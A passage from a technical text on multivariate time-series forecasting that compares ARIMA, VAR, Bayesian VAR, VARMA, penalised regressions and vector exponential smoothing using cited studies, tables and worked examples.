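| Series | ARIMA | Multivariate ARIMA | VAR, fitted once | VAR, re-estimated | Bayesian VAR, fitted once | Bayesian VAR, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 5.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Price level | 1.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Money supply (M1) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
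| Unemployment rate | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Private investment | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Commercial paper rate | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Change in inventories | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| All seven | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Multivariate ARIMA was the most accurate overall, and the ordinary VAR that was fitted only once was the least accurate. The other series seem to have been especially useful for forecasting unemployment. Four quarters ahead, multivariate ARIMA had an RMSE of 0.63 percentage points, compared with 1.72 for univariate ARIMA.

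For prices, univariate ARIMA was the most accurate method at every horizon. Eight quarters ahead, its RMSE was about 3% of the price level, while multivariate ARIMA's was about 13%, a failure that is hard to see in the overall ranks. A likely explanation is a structural break. US inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, but the relations in the joint models were estimated on the high inflation of the 1970s.

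In Bagshaw's pairwise comparisons, the re-estimated VAR beat univariate ARIMA on most of the seven series at every horizon from one to seven quarters. But the ARIMA models kept their 1979 coefficients, so this VAR had the advantage of newer data. ARIMA did better than the VAR fitted once at every horizon except five quarters.

The one-quarter results also illustrate Hyndman and Koehler's objection to ranks. The re-estimated VAR beat ARIMA on four of the seven series, one of them by less than 1%, but its average rank among all six methods was 4.14, worse than ARIMA's 3.86.

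Each series has only 26 one-quarter forecasts and 19 overlapping eight-quarter forecasts. If two methods were equally accurate and their errors were normal with a correlation of 0.8, the gap between their MSEs over 26 quarters would still have a standard deviation of about 24% of the MSE, or roughly 12% of the RMSE. The one-quarter gaps between univariate and multivariate ARIMA for prices and unemployment are much larger than this. The gap for investment is 12%, so it could easily be chance.

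### Too many coefficients for the sample

With six lags of seven series and a constant, each VAR equation had 43 coefficients, estimated from about 122 quarters, or fewer than three per coefficient. The regression formula used earlier for estimation error gives a one-step MSE of 1.55 times the error variance, so the RMSE is 25% higher than it would be with known coefficients. With one lag, the MSE would be 1.07 times the error variance.

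Re-estimation helps a little with this. By mid-1986 the sample had grown enough to bring the factor down to about 1.42, and the newer data also reflected the fall in inflation. Cutting the number of lags would have lowered the factor more, but the model would then have left out any effects that take longer than a quarter or two to appear. Shrinkage keeps the lags and limits how far the data can move their coefficients.

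### The Minnesota prior

The economist Robert Litterman and his colleagues developed the Minnesota prior, which Cao used for Thai tourism, in Minneapolis. A prior is a probability distribution for the coefficients before the model sees the data. The steps for setting this one are:

1. Centre each series on a random walk, with a prior mean of 1 for its own latest value and 0 for the rest. For series that are already growth rates, forecasters often use 0 throughout.
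2. Choose an overall tightness, $\lambda$, which is the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on the series' own latest value. A small $\lambda$ means strong shrinkage.
3. Divide the standard deviation by the lag number.
4. For the lags of other series, multiply by a further factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and adjust for units. A coefficient linking an interest rate in per cent to output in billions of dollars would otherwise shrink by an arbitrary amount.

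The prior standard deviation of the coefficient on lag $l$ of series $j$, in the equation for series $i$, is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{l} \ \text{ if } i=j, \qquad \frac{\lambda\theta}{l}\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j} \ \text{ if } i\neq j,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is usually the residual standard deviation from an autoregression of series $i$ alone.

The last step is to combine the prior with the data. With prior means $b_0$, a diagonal matrix $V$ of prior variances and a known error variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate for one equation is

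$$\hat b = \left(\frac{X'X}{\sigma^2} + V^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X'y}{\sigma^2} + V^{-1}b_0\right),$$

where $X$ holds the lagged values and $y$ the outcomes. Where the data are informative, the first term in each bracket dominates and the estimate is close to least squares. Where they aren't, it stays near the prior mean.

The arithmetic is easy if the predictors are uncorrelated noise with the same variance as the errors. With a prior mean of 0 and $\theta = 1$, the estimate is the least squares coefficient multiplied by

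$$\frac{T\lambda^2}{T\lambda^2 + l^2}.$$

For 100 observations and $\lambda = 0.2$, this keeps 80% of the coefficient at the first lag, 50% at the second, 20% at the fourth and 10% at the sixth.

If all the true coefficients are zero, the estimation errors in a seven-series, six-lag equation then reduce forecast accuracy about as much as those from 8 freely estimated coefficients would, rather than 43. By the large-sample approximation, the one-step MSE factor falls from 1.43 to 1.08.

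Shrinkage harms forecasts when a true coefficient is far from its prior mean. In the earlier worked example, $y_2$ affected $y_1$ one month later with a coefficient of 0.5, and using it lowered the one-step MSE by 0.25. Shrinking that coefficient to 0.4 raises the MSE by only 0.01. If the effect took four months to arrive, the same prior would shrink the coefficient to 0.1 and lose 0.16 of the 0.25 reduction. The prior therefore suits systems in which recent values matter most. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, likewise stress that a Bayesian VAR's performance depends on where the prior is centred and how tight it is.

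Among the models that Bagshaw fitted only once, the Bayesian VAR beat the ordinary VAR one quarter ahead on six of the seven series, with an RMSE 42% lower for unemployment and 21% lower for real GNP. Eight quarters ahead, it was better on only four. Bagshaw used a standard Minnesota prior from a software package, without tuning it to these data. Overall, the Bayesian VARs were about as accurate as univariate ARIMA. Re-estimating the Bayesian VAR each quarter unexpectedly made it less accurate on average, though over only 26 quarters this may be due to chance.

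### Bayesian VARs on about 20 series

Current Bayesian VARs are often larger. For example, *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) uses 22 quarterly series, mostly from FRED-QD, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database of US macroeconomic data.

Trinh, Zhang and Hou (2025), in *Macroeconomic real-time forecasts of univariate models with flexible error structures*, tested Bayesian VARs against single-series models on 20 US series. They forecast one to eight quarters ahead over 1999 to mid-2022, and gave each model only the data published by the forecast date. Statistical agencies often revise figures such as GDP, so a test on revised data gives the models information that no forecaster had at the time.

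The 19 models comprise seven autoregressions, seven unobserved components models and five VARs. The unobserved components models represent a series as a level that changes randomly over time, plus noise. The basic version gives the same point forecasts as simple exponential smoothing. Other versions let the error variance change over time, allow for occasional very large errors, or add autocorrelation to the errors. The table shows the number of series for which each group contained the model with the lowest RMSE.

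| Quarters ahead | Autoregressions (7 models) | Unobserved components (7 models) | Bayesian VARs (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

A single-series model was the most accurate for 18 of the 20 series one quarter ahead. However, 14 of the 19 models were single-series models, so if all 19 had been equally good, the VARs would have been best for about five series by chance. They were best for two to four, somewhat fewer than expected by chance, although by mean absolute error they were best for five series eight quarters ahead. The VARs were consistently the best models for the money supply measure M2, so other series probably contain information about it.

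A four-lag VAR on 20 series has 81 coefficients per equation, and the first training sample had 136 quarters. Without shrinkage, the regression formula gives an MSE factor of 2.5, so the VARs could hardly have competed without a prior. Trinh and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.2$ and shrank the coefficients on other series' lags no more than those on a series' own lags. They also centred the prior for every coefficient on 0, although unemployment and interest rates entered as levels, for which a random walk is a more natural starting point. They used BIC to choose each autoregression's lag length but gave every VAR four lags. A prior tuned to the data might have narrowed the gap.

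### VARMA against VAR

Multivariate ARIMA's success in Bagshaw's test suggests that the lack of moving-average terms may also hurt a VAR's forecasts. If monthly changes in a series follow a moving average with $\theta_1 = -0.75$, the equivalent autoregression has coefficients of size $0.75^k$ at lag $k$, which first fall below 0.05 at lag 11. A three-series VAR with 11 lags has 34 coefficients per equation, compared with seven for a VARMA(1,1).

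The obstacle is that different VARMA coefficients can describe exactly the same process. In the earlier worked example, $y_2$ was pure noise, so last month's value of $y_2$ and last month's error in $y_2$ were the same number. In a VARMA containing both, the coefficient of 0.5 could be assigned to either. Athanasopoulos and Vahid (2008), in *VARMA versus VAR for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, identify redundant coefficients by looking for combinations of the series with especially simple dynamics, such as one that is pure noise.

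They argue from US data that forecasters have no compelling reason to restrict themselves to VARs. The slides in which Athanasopoulos and Vahid presented the work give the design. From 40 monthly series covering 1959 to 1998, they formed 50 systems of three variables. They estimated the models on the first 300 months and forecast up to 15 months ahead over the remaining 180. Diebold–Mariano tests at the 5% level gave these results for VARs with lag lengths chosen by AIC or BIC:

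| Months ahead | VARMA better than AIC's VAR | VARMA worse than AIC's VAR | VARMA better than BIC's VAR | VARMA worse than BIC's VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 14% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| 12 | 10% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| 15 | 10% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of the 50 systems. VARMA won significantly more often than it lost in every comparison but one, which was a tie. At the one-month horizon, however, VARMA and the VAR selected by AIC did not differ significantly in 31 systems. The 50 systems are not independent, because each series appears in nearly four of them on average. Setting some of the VAR coefficients to zero did not improve the VARs' record.

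Athanasopoulos and Vahid used simulations to look for the reason. They fitted a VARMA to four quarterly series (GDP growth, inflation, a short-term interest rate and the gap between long and short rates), generated artificial data from it, and then strengthened, weakened or removed its moving-average part. They concluded that a VAR with a finite number of lags can't approximate the moving-average terms well.

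Model selection may also have influenced the comparison. Choosing the VARMA models required a sequence of tests on each system, while the VARs needed only an information criterion, and Athanasopoulos and Vahid listed a fully automatic VARMA procedure as future work. Their VARs also did not use shrinkage. Chan and Eisenstat (2015) attribute much of the success of VARs in macroeconomic forecasting to methods that control the number of free parameters, which researchers had hardly developed for VARMA models. But shrinkage may not remove the VARMA advantage entirely, since Dufour and Pelletier (2021) cite work by Dias and Kapetanios in which VARMA models forecast better than Bayesian VARs and factor models. Vector exponential smoothing, which de Silva tested on Australian macroeconomic data, is a more restricted way to include moving-average terms in a joint model.

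### Two smaller comparisons

In *Naïve, ARIMA, nonparametric, transfer function and VAR models* (2004), Thomakos and Guerard tested transfer functions as well as VARs and found that two-series models did better than single-series ones. A transfer function predicts one series from the past of another but, unlike a VAR, allows no effect in the other direction. All the types of model beat the no-change forecast. With 100 observations and two lags, adding a second series raises the one-step MSE by only about 2%, so even a weak relation between the series can offset this increase.

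A Turkish study seems to point the other way. Erkekoglu, Garang and Deng (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Forecast Accuracies for ARIMA, Exponential Smoothing and VAR*, used quarterly private consumption, exports and GDP from 1998 to 2017, with the last five years for testing. They report that ARIMA was best and exponential smoothing worst. These are the RMSEs for quarterly growth, measured as changes in logarithms:

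| Series | ARIMA | VAR | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Exports | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| GDP | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.077 |

The three methods rank in the same order for all three series, but some rankings change with the error measure. For exports, the VAR had a slightly lower mean absolute error than ARIMA. Exponential smoothing had lower percentage errors than the VAR for consumption and exports, but percentage errors mean little for growth rates, which are often close to zero. For GDP, ARIMA ranked first among the three methods, but its RMSE was 5% higher than that of a no-change forecast.

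The lag length probably matters more than the choice between ARIMA and VAR. The best lag length for the VAR was seven by AIC, four by Hannan–Quinn and one by BIC. Erkekoglu and colleagues used seven lags, which require 22 coefficients per equation, whereas one lag requires four. If they estimated the model only on data before 2013, they had about 52 usable quarters, and the regression formula implies an RMSE about 33% higher than with known coefficients. This increase is larger than the VAR's shortfall against ARIMA on any of the series. The printed AIC values also imply that the lags were chosen using 70 observations. Only 59 quarterly changes were available before 2013, so the choice must have used data from the test period.

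The result for exponential smoothing is even harder to interpret. The ARIMA models for consumption and GDP are first-order moving averages of the differenced series, with coefficients of −0.82 and −0.78. Apart from a small constant, they are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha$ of 0.18 and 0.22. ARIMA's lead on those two series therefore comes from how the study applied the methods, for example which version of the data it smoothed or how it set $\alpha$.

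Twenty quarters from one country provide little evidence about which method forecasts better. By the same calculation as for Bagshaw's data, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 13% in RMSE over 20 forecasts, and the three series are too closely related to count as three separate tests. Erkekoglu and colleagues note that Bilgili had earlier reached a different conclusion for Turkish consumption, preferring a combination of VAR and exponential smoothing to ARIMA.

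### Forecasting inflation from 120 other series

Long monthly data sets allow a much better test of whether other series improve a forecast. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, used 121 series from FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD, from January 1960 to December 2025. They forecast US consumer price inflation with one equation of a joint model. The equation contained four lags of inflation and the latest value of each of the other 120 series. They fitted a separate direct regression for each horizon, on a rolling window of 360 or 492 months.

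Least squares on 125 coefficients would be wasteful even with 360 months, so they compared several penalties. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, which sets many of them exactly to zero but also shrinks the large ones. Their own method, broken adaptive ridge (BAR), repeatedly minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y_t - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{\tilde\beta_j^2},$$

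where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the estimate from the previous round. A coefficient of 0.01 in the last round has a penalty weight of 10,000 in this one, whereas a coefficient of 0.5 has a weight of 4. Small coefficients therefore collapse to zero and large ones hardly shrink. By contrast, the Minnesota prior normally leaves every coefficient in the model.

The table gives RMSE relative to an AR(1) for inflation, so values below 1 favour the larger model.

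| Test period | Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | BAR | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 1990–2019 | Lasso | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 2020–2021 | BAR | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| 2020–2021 | Lasso | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2022–2025 | BAR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 2022–2025 | Lasso | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

In the 30 years before the pandemic, BAR's one-month RMSE was 14% lower than the AR(1)'s (a 26% lower MSE). Its advantage fell to 3% at three months, and it had no advantage at 12 months. Theory predicts this pattern for a stationary system.

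Some of the one-month gain may not come from the other series. The larger model can use four lags of inflation and the AR(1) only one, so a longer autoregression might have captured part of the improvement. An AR(1) is a common benchmark for FRED-MD, and *MACROCAST* (2026) also uses it to judge a pretrained forecasting model, but it is a poor substitute for a well-chosen ARIMA. Cubadda and colleagues also used revised data from June 2026, unlike Trinh and colleagues.

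The results for 2020 and 2021 are erratic. One version of the lasso had a one-month RMSE 29% higher than the AR(1)'s, but a mean absolute error 7% lower. A few very large errors can produce that combination, and with only 24 months in the period, the ranking by RMSE depends on them.

### Pandemic observations in a VAR

The pandemic made VAR forecasts less reliable at the time and distorted the coefficients of any model estimated afterwards.

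Suppose several unrelated monthly series each follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 and error variance 1, and a forecaster has 240 months of data. In a normal month, the estimation error in each lag coefficient adds about 1/240 of the error variance to the MSE. When every series has dropped to −20, it adds 1.25 times the error variance, because the coefficient errors are multiplied by much larger values. A separate autoregression has only one lag coefficient, but each equation in a one-lag VAR on 20 series has 20, so estimation error adds 25 times the error variance to the MSE of each VAR forecast.

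Suppose one series falls from its average to −20, rebounds to 5 the next month and then returns to its average. When the forecaster re-estimates the autoregression, these few months outweigh the previous 20 years of data, and the coefficient drops from 0.5 to about 0.08. If a second, unrelated series collapses and rebounds in the same months, a VAR on the two estimates the first series' coefficient as 0.23 on its own past and −0.27 on the other series, whose true effect is zero.

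If the old dynamics then resume, the distorted coefficients in this example raise the one-step MSE by about 23% for the autoregression and 19% for the VAR. Only the VAR's coefficients also show a spurious relation between the series.

A VAR with $n$ variables normally has $n$ economic shocks. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) describes the pandemic as adding a health shock that the model does not separate from the economic ones. Adding COVID-19 indicators as predictors to a six-variable VAR restored the pre-pandemic form of the estimated responses to economic shocks. Forecasting with this approach requires an assumption about the future course of the disease.

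Another remedy is to model the pandemic months as unusually noisy. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) describes two versions. Lenza and Primiceri allow much larger error variances for those months, while Carriero, Clark and colleagues treat the observations as outliers. In the one-series example, setting the error standard deviation to 15 for the two months after the collapse gives each 1/225 of the normal weight in estimation and returns the coefficient to about 0.50.

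A third approach, used in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020), replaces the VAR's linear equations with regression trees. The trees can put the pandemic months on a separate branch without changing the rest of the model. This VAR estimated current GDP growth more accurately than a linear VAR, especially around the pandemic.

Comparisons over the pandemic period don't consistently favour either separate or joint models. Trinh and colleagues found that unobserved components models forecast best one quarter ahead for 2020 to mid-2022. Eight quarters ahead, VARs with flexible error variances gave the best probability forecasts for 14 of the 20 series, but the period contains only ten quarters. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), a benchmark VAR with changing error variances performed well one step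 ahead in normal times, while versions with dynamic factors were more accurate during both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

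## Exponential smoothing for several series at once

A VAR differs from separate ETS models in two ways. It uses the other series, and it replaces exponential smoothing with autoregression, so either change could explain a better or worse result. Vector exponential smoothing also uses the other series but keeps the smoothing. Comparing it with separate ETS models therefore shows the effect of joint modelling, and comparing it with a VAR shows the effect of switching to autoregression.

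### The smoothing matrix

The simplest version gives each of $K$ series a level and updates all the levels together:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_t = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + G\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t.$$

These are the equations of simple exponential smoothing, except that a $K \times K$ smoothing matrix $G$ replaces the single weight $\alpha$. The diagonal entries of $G$ determine how far each level moves after an error in its own series, and the off-diagonal entries determine how far it moves after errors in the other series. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, the model is equivalent to $K$ separate smoothing models.

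For two tourism regions, A and B, suppose that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forecast for region A was 100, and so was the outcome. The forecast for region B was 60, but the outcome was 70. Separate smoothing would leave region A's level at 100, because its forecast was right. The joint model raises it by half of region B's error, to 105, and forecasts 105 for every future month. Region B's level rises to 65. Region A's errors have no effect on region B, because the entry in the second row and first column is zero.

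Subtracting last month's observation equation from this month's gives

$$\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{y}_{t-1} = \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t + (G - I)\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{t-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a VARMA model for the monthly changes with no autoregressive part, the joint counterpart of ARIMA(0,1,1). A VAR can match it only with infinitely many lags. As de Silva (2008), in *Vector Exponential Smoothing*, points out, a VAR also has one source of error per series, so the two models differ only in how those errors affect later values.

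If the two regions' errors are independent with variance 1 and the coefficients are known, the one-step MSEs for region A are:

| Method | Region A's past only | Both regions' pasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Autoregression on monthly changes, one lag | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Autoregression on monthly changes, four lags | 1.42 | 1.07 |

Using region B's past reduces the MSE of smoothing by 29%. Switching from separate smoothing to a one-lag VAR reduces it by only 3%, which might suggest that region B hardly matters. A four-lag VAR recovers most of the gain, but each equation has nine coefficients, and estimating them from 80 months of data would raise the MSE to about 1.19. The example favours smoothing because a smoothing model generated the data. In the earlier worked example, where a one-lag VAR generated the data, smoothing did much worse than autoregression.

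The gain also lasts longer here than in that stationary example. Region B's errors move region A's level permanently, so using them lowers the MSE by the same 0.41 at every horizon. As a share of total MSE, the gain falls from 29% one month ahead to 18% at four months and 12% at eight.

### How much a closely related series helps

Two series can have almost the same underlying movements and still be of little use to each other. Poloni and Sbrana (2014), in *A note on forecasting demand using the multivariate exponential smoothing framework*, start from a model in which each observation is a hidden level plus noise, and each level follows a random walk. If $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks to the levels, $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is that of the noise, and $Q = \Sigma_\eta\Sigma_\epsilon^{-1}$, their result gives the best smoothing matrix as

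$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Q^2 + 4Q)^{1/2} - Q\right].$$

Suppose the level shocks in two tourism regions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise is independent sampling error from the visitor survey, also with variance 1. The formula gives a weight of 0.50 on a region's own error and 0.23 on the other region's. The one-step MSE is 2.50, about 5% lower than the 2.62 from separate smoothing. The second region's figure serves as another noisy reading of a similar level, but much of the forecast error comes from next month's level shock and noise, which no past data can predict.

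If the noise also had a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the same weather affects both regions, $Q$ would be the identity matrix. The best $G$ would have 0.62 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and joint smoothing would give the same forecasts as separate smoothing. Using the other series improves the forecasts only when the ratio of lasting to temporary movements differs between the two series, or between the movements they share and those specific to each.

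Poloni and Sbrana say vector smoothing has been neglected because it is hard to estimate. Maximum likelihood has to search over every entry of the matrix at once, which becomes slower and less reliable as series are added. They instead fit a single-series model to each series and to the sum of each pair, then calculate the joint coefficients from the results. Eight series require 36 of these single-series models. In their simulations, this method was at least as accurate as maximum likelihood. It requires the covariance between one month's changes and the previous month's to be symmetric, which rules out one-way effects such as region B's effect on region A in the first example.

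### Trends, seasons and restrictions

Vector smoothing can also include trends and seasonal patterns. tsmodels' *tsvets package*, the documentation for an R package, gives the one-step forecast as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + \Phi\mathbf{b}_{t-1} + \mathbf{s}_{t-m},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ holds the slopes, $\mathbf{s}$ the seasonal effects, $m$ is the number of seasons in a year and $\Phi$ is a matrix of damping coefficients. The slopes and seasonal effects have smoothing matrices of their own.

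Each matrix can be full, diagonal, common or grouped. A full matrix has $K^2$ weights and lets every series' errors affect every other series. A diagonal matrix has one weight per series and no effects between series. A common matrix uses the same weight for all series, and a grouped matrix uses one weight for each group of series. Like the pooled regression on M4, a common weight reduces estimation error without letting a forecast error in region B affect the forecast for region A.

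### The first comparisons with VAR

de Silva, Hyndman and Snyder (2010), in *The vector innovations structural time series framework*, illustrated vector smoothing on Australian exchange rates against the British pound and the US dollar. They then compared its forecasts with those of common single-series and joint methods on series from a large macroeconomic database. de Silva (2010), in *Forecasting Australian Macroeconomic variables, evaluating innovations state space approaches*, describes the outcome on these US data as favourable to vector smoothing, including against VAR.

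de Silva's own experiment covers four Australian series: real GDP per person, the 90-day interest rate, annual inflation and a measure of unemployment based on hours worked. The joint models also include US real GDP per person, the US Treasury bill rate, Australia's terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) and its trade-weighted exchange rate. These four extra series can improve the forecasts of the Australian ones, but de Silva did not score forecasts of them.

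The first training sample covered 80 quarters, from the start of 1986 to the end of 2005. de Silva forecast up to eight quarters ahead, added a quarter to the sample and repeated the process until the data ran out at the end of 2009. This gave 16 forecasts of each series one quarter ahead and nine forecasts eight quarters ahead.

AIC selected the form of the ETS, ARIMA and vector smoothing models and the number of lags in the VAR, up to a maximum of three. The limit mattered because AIC can select far too many lags when the system is large and the sample is short. With eight lags, each VAR equation would have had 65 coefficients and only 72 usable quarters. With a limit of three, AIC's penalty is normally large enough to exclude useless lags. Even so, a three-lag VAR has 25 coefficients per equation. By the earlier regression formula for estimation error, its one-step MSE is 1.49 times the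 error variance, compared with 1.13 times for a one-lag VAR.

de Silva also introduced a vector model that splits each series into a permanent level and a temporary component:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{y}_t &= \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t, \\
\boldsymbol{\ell}_t &= \boldsymbol{\ell}_{t-1} + G\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t, \\
\mathbf{c}_t &= \Phi_1\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \Phi_2\mathbf{c}_{t-2} + H\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t.
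\end{aligned}$$

The level behaves as in vector smoothing, while the temporary component follows an autoregression and decays to zero. With a diagonal $H$, this permanent–temporary model has 200 coefficients for eight series, the same number as a three-lag VAR, so if it forecasts better than the VAR, the reason can't be that it has fewer coefficients.

### Results by horizon

The table gives the share of cases in which each method was the most accurate of the five, and its average rank, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. One rank column in de Silva's paper has the wrong heading. If the rank columns are in the same order as the share columns, they fit de Silva's remark that ETS and ARIMA did relatively well at one and two quarters.

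| Quarters ahead | Measure | ARIMA | ETS | VAR | Vector smoothing | Permanent–temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most accurate | 17% | 17% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| 1 | Average rank | 2.56 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| 2 | Most accurate | 13% | 10% | 22% | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | Average rank | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| 3–4 | Most accurate | 12% | 13% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 3–4 | Average rank | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 2.86 |
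| 5–6 | Most accurate | 10% | 7% | 32% | 20% | 32% |
| 5–6 | Average rank | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.12 | 2.52 |
| 7–8 | Most accurate | 9% | 9% | 25% | 16% | 41% |
| 7–8 | Average rank | 2.95 | 2.89 | 3.55 | 3.20 | 2.41 |

The shares for one and two quarters add up to only 85% and 80%, so the ranks are a safer guide there.

One quarter ahead, all three joint models ranked behind both single-series models. Vector smoothing was 0.40 behind ETS but only 0.14 ahead of VAR. The VAR's poor performance at this horizon therefore seems to come mostly from modelling eight series jointly and much less from using autoregression, and estimation error is the obvious explanation.

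Chance could account for some of these differences. If the five methods were equally good and the 64 one-quarter rankings were independent, the gap between two average ranks would have a standard deviation of 0.28. ARIMA's lead of 0.77 over VAR is more than twice that, but its lead of 0.23 over ETS is less than one standard deviation. The four series are related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In a separate comparison that included the naïve forecast but not ARIMA or VAR, the naïve forecast had the best average rank one quarter ahead (2.48, compared with 2.71 for ETS).

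At seven to eight quarters, the permanent–temporary model is the best of the five methods, with an average rank of 2.41, and VAR is the worst, with 3.55. Both are joint models, and the single-series models fall between them, so at this horizon the form of the joint model matters more than whether the model is joint. VAR's poor result may depend partly on whether de Silva fitted it to levels or to changes, which the paper doesn't specify.

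De Silva chose the number of lags in the permanent–temporary model by comparing the errors of versions with one, two and three lags on the test forecasts, and took the two-lag version into the later comparisons. This gave the model an advantage over the others, which were selected by AIC from the training data alone. A forecaster in 2005 would not have known to pick two lags. The number of lags affected the model's ranking against the naïve forecast. When all three versions were compared with that forecast, the average ranks at seven to eight quarters were 2.14 with two lags, 2.55 with three and 2.70 with one, against 2.61 for the naïve forecast.

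The long-horizon results also come almost entirely from the global financial crisis, since the outcomes for the nine eight-quarter forecasts run from the end of 2007 to the end of 2009. A model that happened to forecast a return to lower interest rates or higher unemployment would have done well for reasons that may not apply in other periods.

### Often first, but badly ranked

VAR was the most accurate method in 32% of the forecasts five to six quarters ahead, compared with 7% for ETS, but their average ranks were almost identical, at 3.13 and 3.12. When VAR wasn't first, its average rank was $(3.13 - 0.32)/0.68 = 4.1$, so it was usually fourth or last. The same calculation gives 3.3 for ETS, which was rarely the best or the worst.

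A method whose forecasts are far from the rest tends to be either the most accurate or the least accurate. Suppose four methods forecast 100, 101, 102 and 103, and the VAR forecasts 110. The VAR is the most accurate if the outcome is above 106.5 and the least accurate if it is below 105, so it ranks in the middle only if the outcome falls between those values. When outcomes are near the other four forecasts, those methods split the wins. ETS forecasts of Australian inflation and unemployment were almost indistinguishable from naïve ones, so wins for that kind of forecast were split between several methods.

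A damped-trend version of vector smoothing is a more extreme case. In the comparison with the naïve forecast, it was the most accurate of five methods in 32% of the seven- and eight-quarter forecasts, but its average rank of 3.68 was the worst. When it wasn't first, its average rank was 4.9, so it was nearly always last. de Silva counts it among the better models, but that is true only of how often it came first. ETS would be a better choice for someone who has to rely on a single forecast. The damped-trend model may still be useful in an average of several methods, because its errors are less like those of the others.

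### Tourist arrivals from 11 countries

The VARs in the 2011 tourism competition linked tourism demand to incomes and prices. *Multivariate exponential smoothing for forecasting tourist arrivals* (2012), by George Athanasopoulos and Ashton de Silva, linked tourist flows to one another, using arrivals in Australia and New Zealand from 11 source countries. The joint models had a level, a trend or damped trend, and a seasonal pattern that could change over time. They generally forecast more accurately than the single-series alternatives.

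This is better evidence on related series than the competition provides, and it favours joint modelling. The flows are likely to be linked because an airline strike or a strong Australian dollar may affect visitors from several countries. If the effect shows up in one country's figures first, the other forecasts can adjust. But the comparison was with single-series models, so it doesn't show whether a VAR on the same arrivals would have done as well.

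According to tsmodels, Athanasopoulos and de Silva assumed that errors in the same period are uncorrelated across series, which makes estimation much faster. This assumption is doubtful for arrivals at the same destination. Ignoring a positive correlation makes prediction intervals for total arrivals too narrow, as with the two regions in the earlier example.

### Sharing parameters across series

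Full smoothing matrices are impractical for short histories. Retailers often have only two or three years of sales for a product, and estimating the seasonal patterns alone can take most of the information in those data. In a tsmodels example, the model fitted to eight monthly series of sales by Australian newsagents has 121 parameters. Only nine are smoothing weights, and most of the rest are starting values for the seasonal patterns.

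*A new taxonomy for vector exponential smoothing*, by Svetunkov, Chen and Boylan (2023), sets out what related series can share in the model: smoothing parameters, initial values or components. The forecaster chooses among these restrictions using an information criterion. Series with a common initial seasonal pattern each update their own copy of it, while series with a common seasonal component keep the same pattern throughout.

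Sharing parameters across series can greatly reduce the number to estimate. Eight separate monthly models, each with a level and a seasonal pattern, have 112 parameters, because each series needs two smoothing weights, a starting level and 11 free seasonal values. If the series share the two weights and the initial seasonal pattern, the total falls to 21.

*Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series* (Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov, 2023) cites two earlier studies that give some evidence for sharing weights across series. In a 1998 comparison by Fildes and colleagues on telecommunications data, common weights for level and trend beat individually optimised ones, even though nobody had optimised the common values. In a 2004 study of 56 products in three families, common seasonal weights did better than individual ones.

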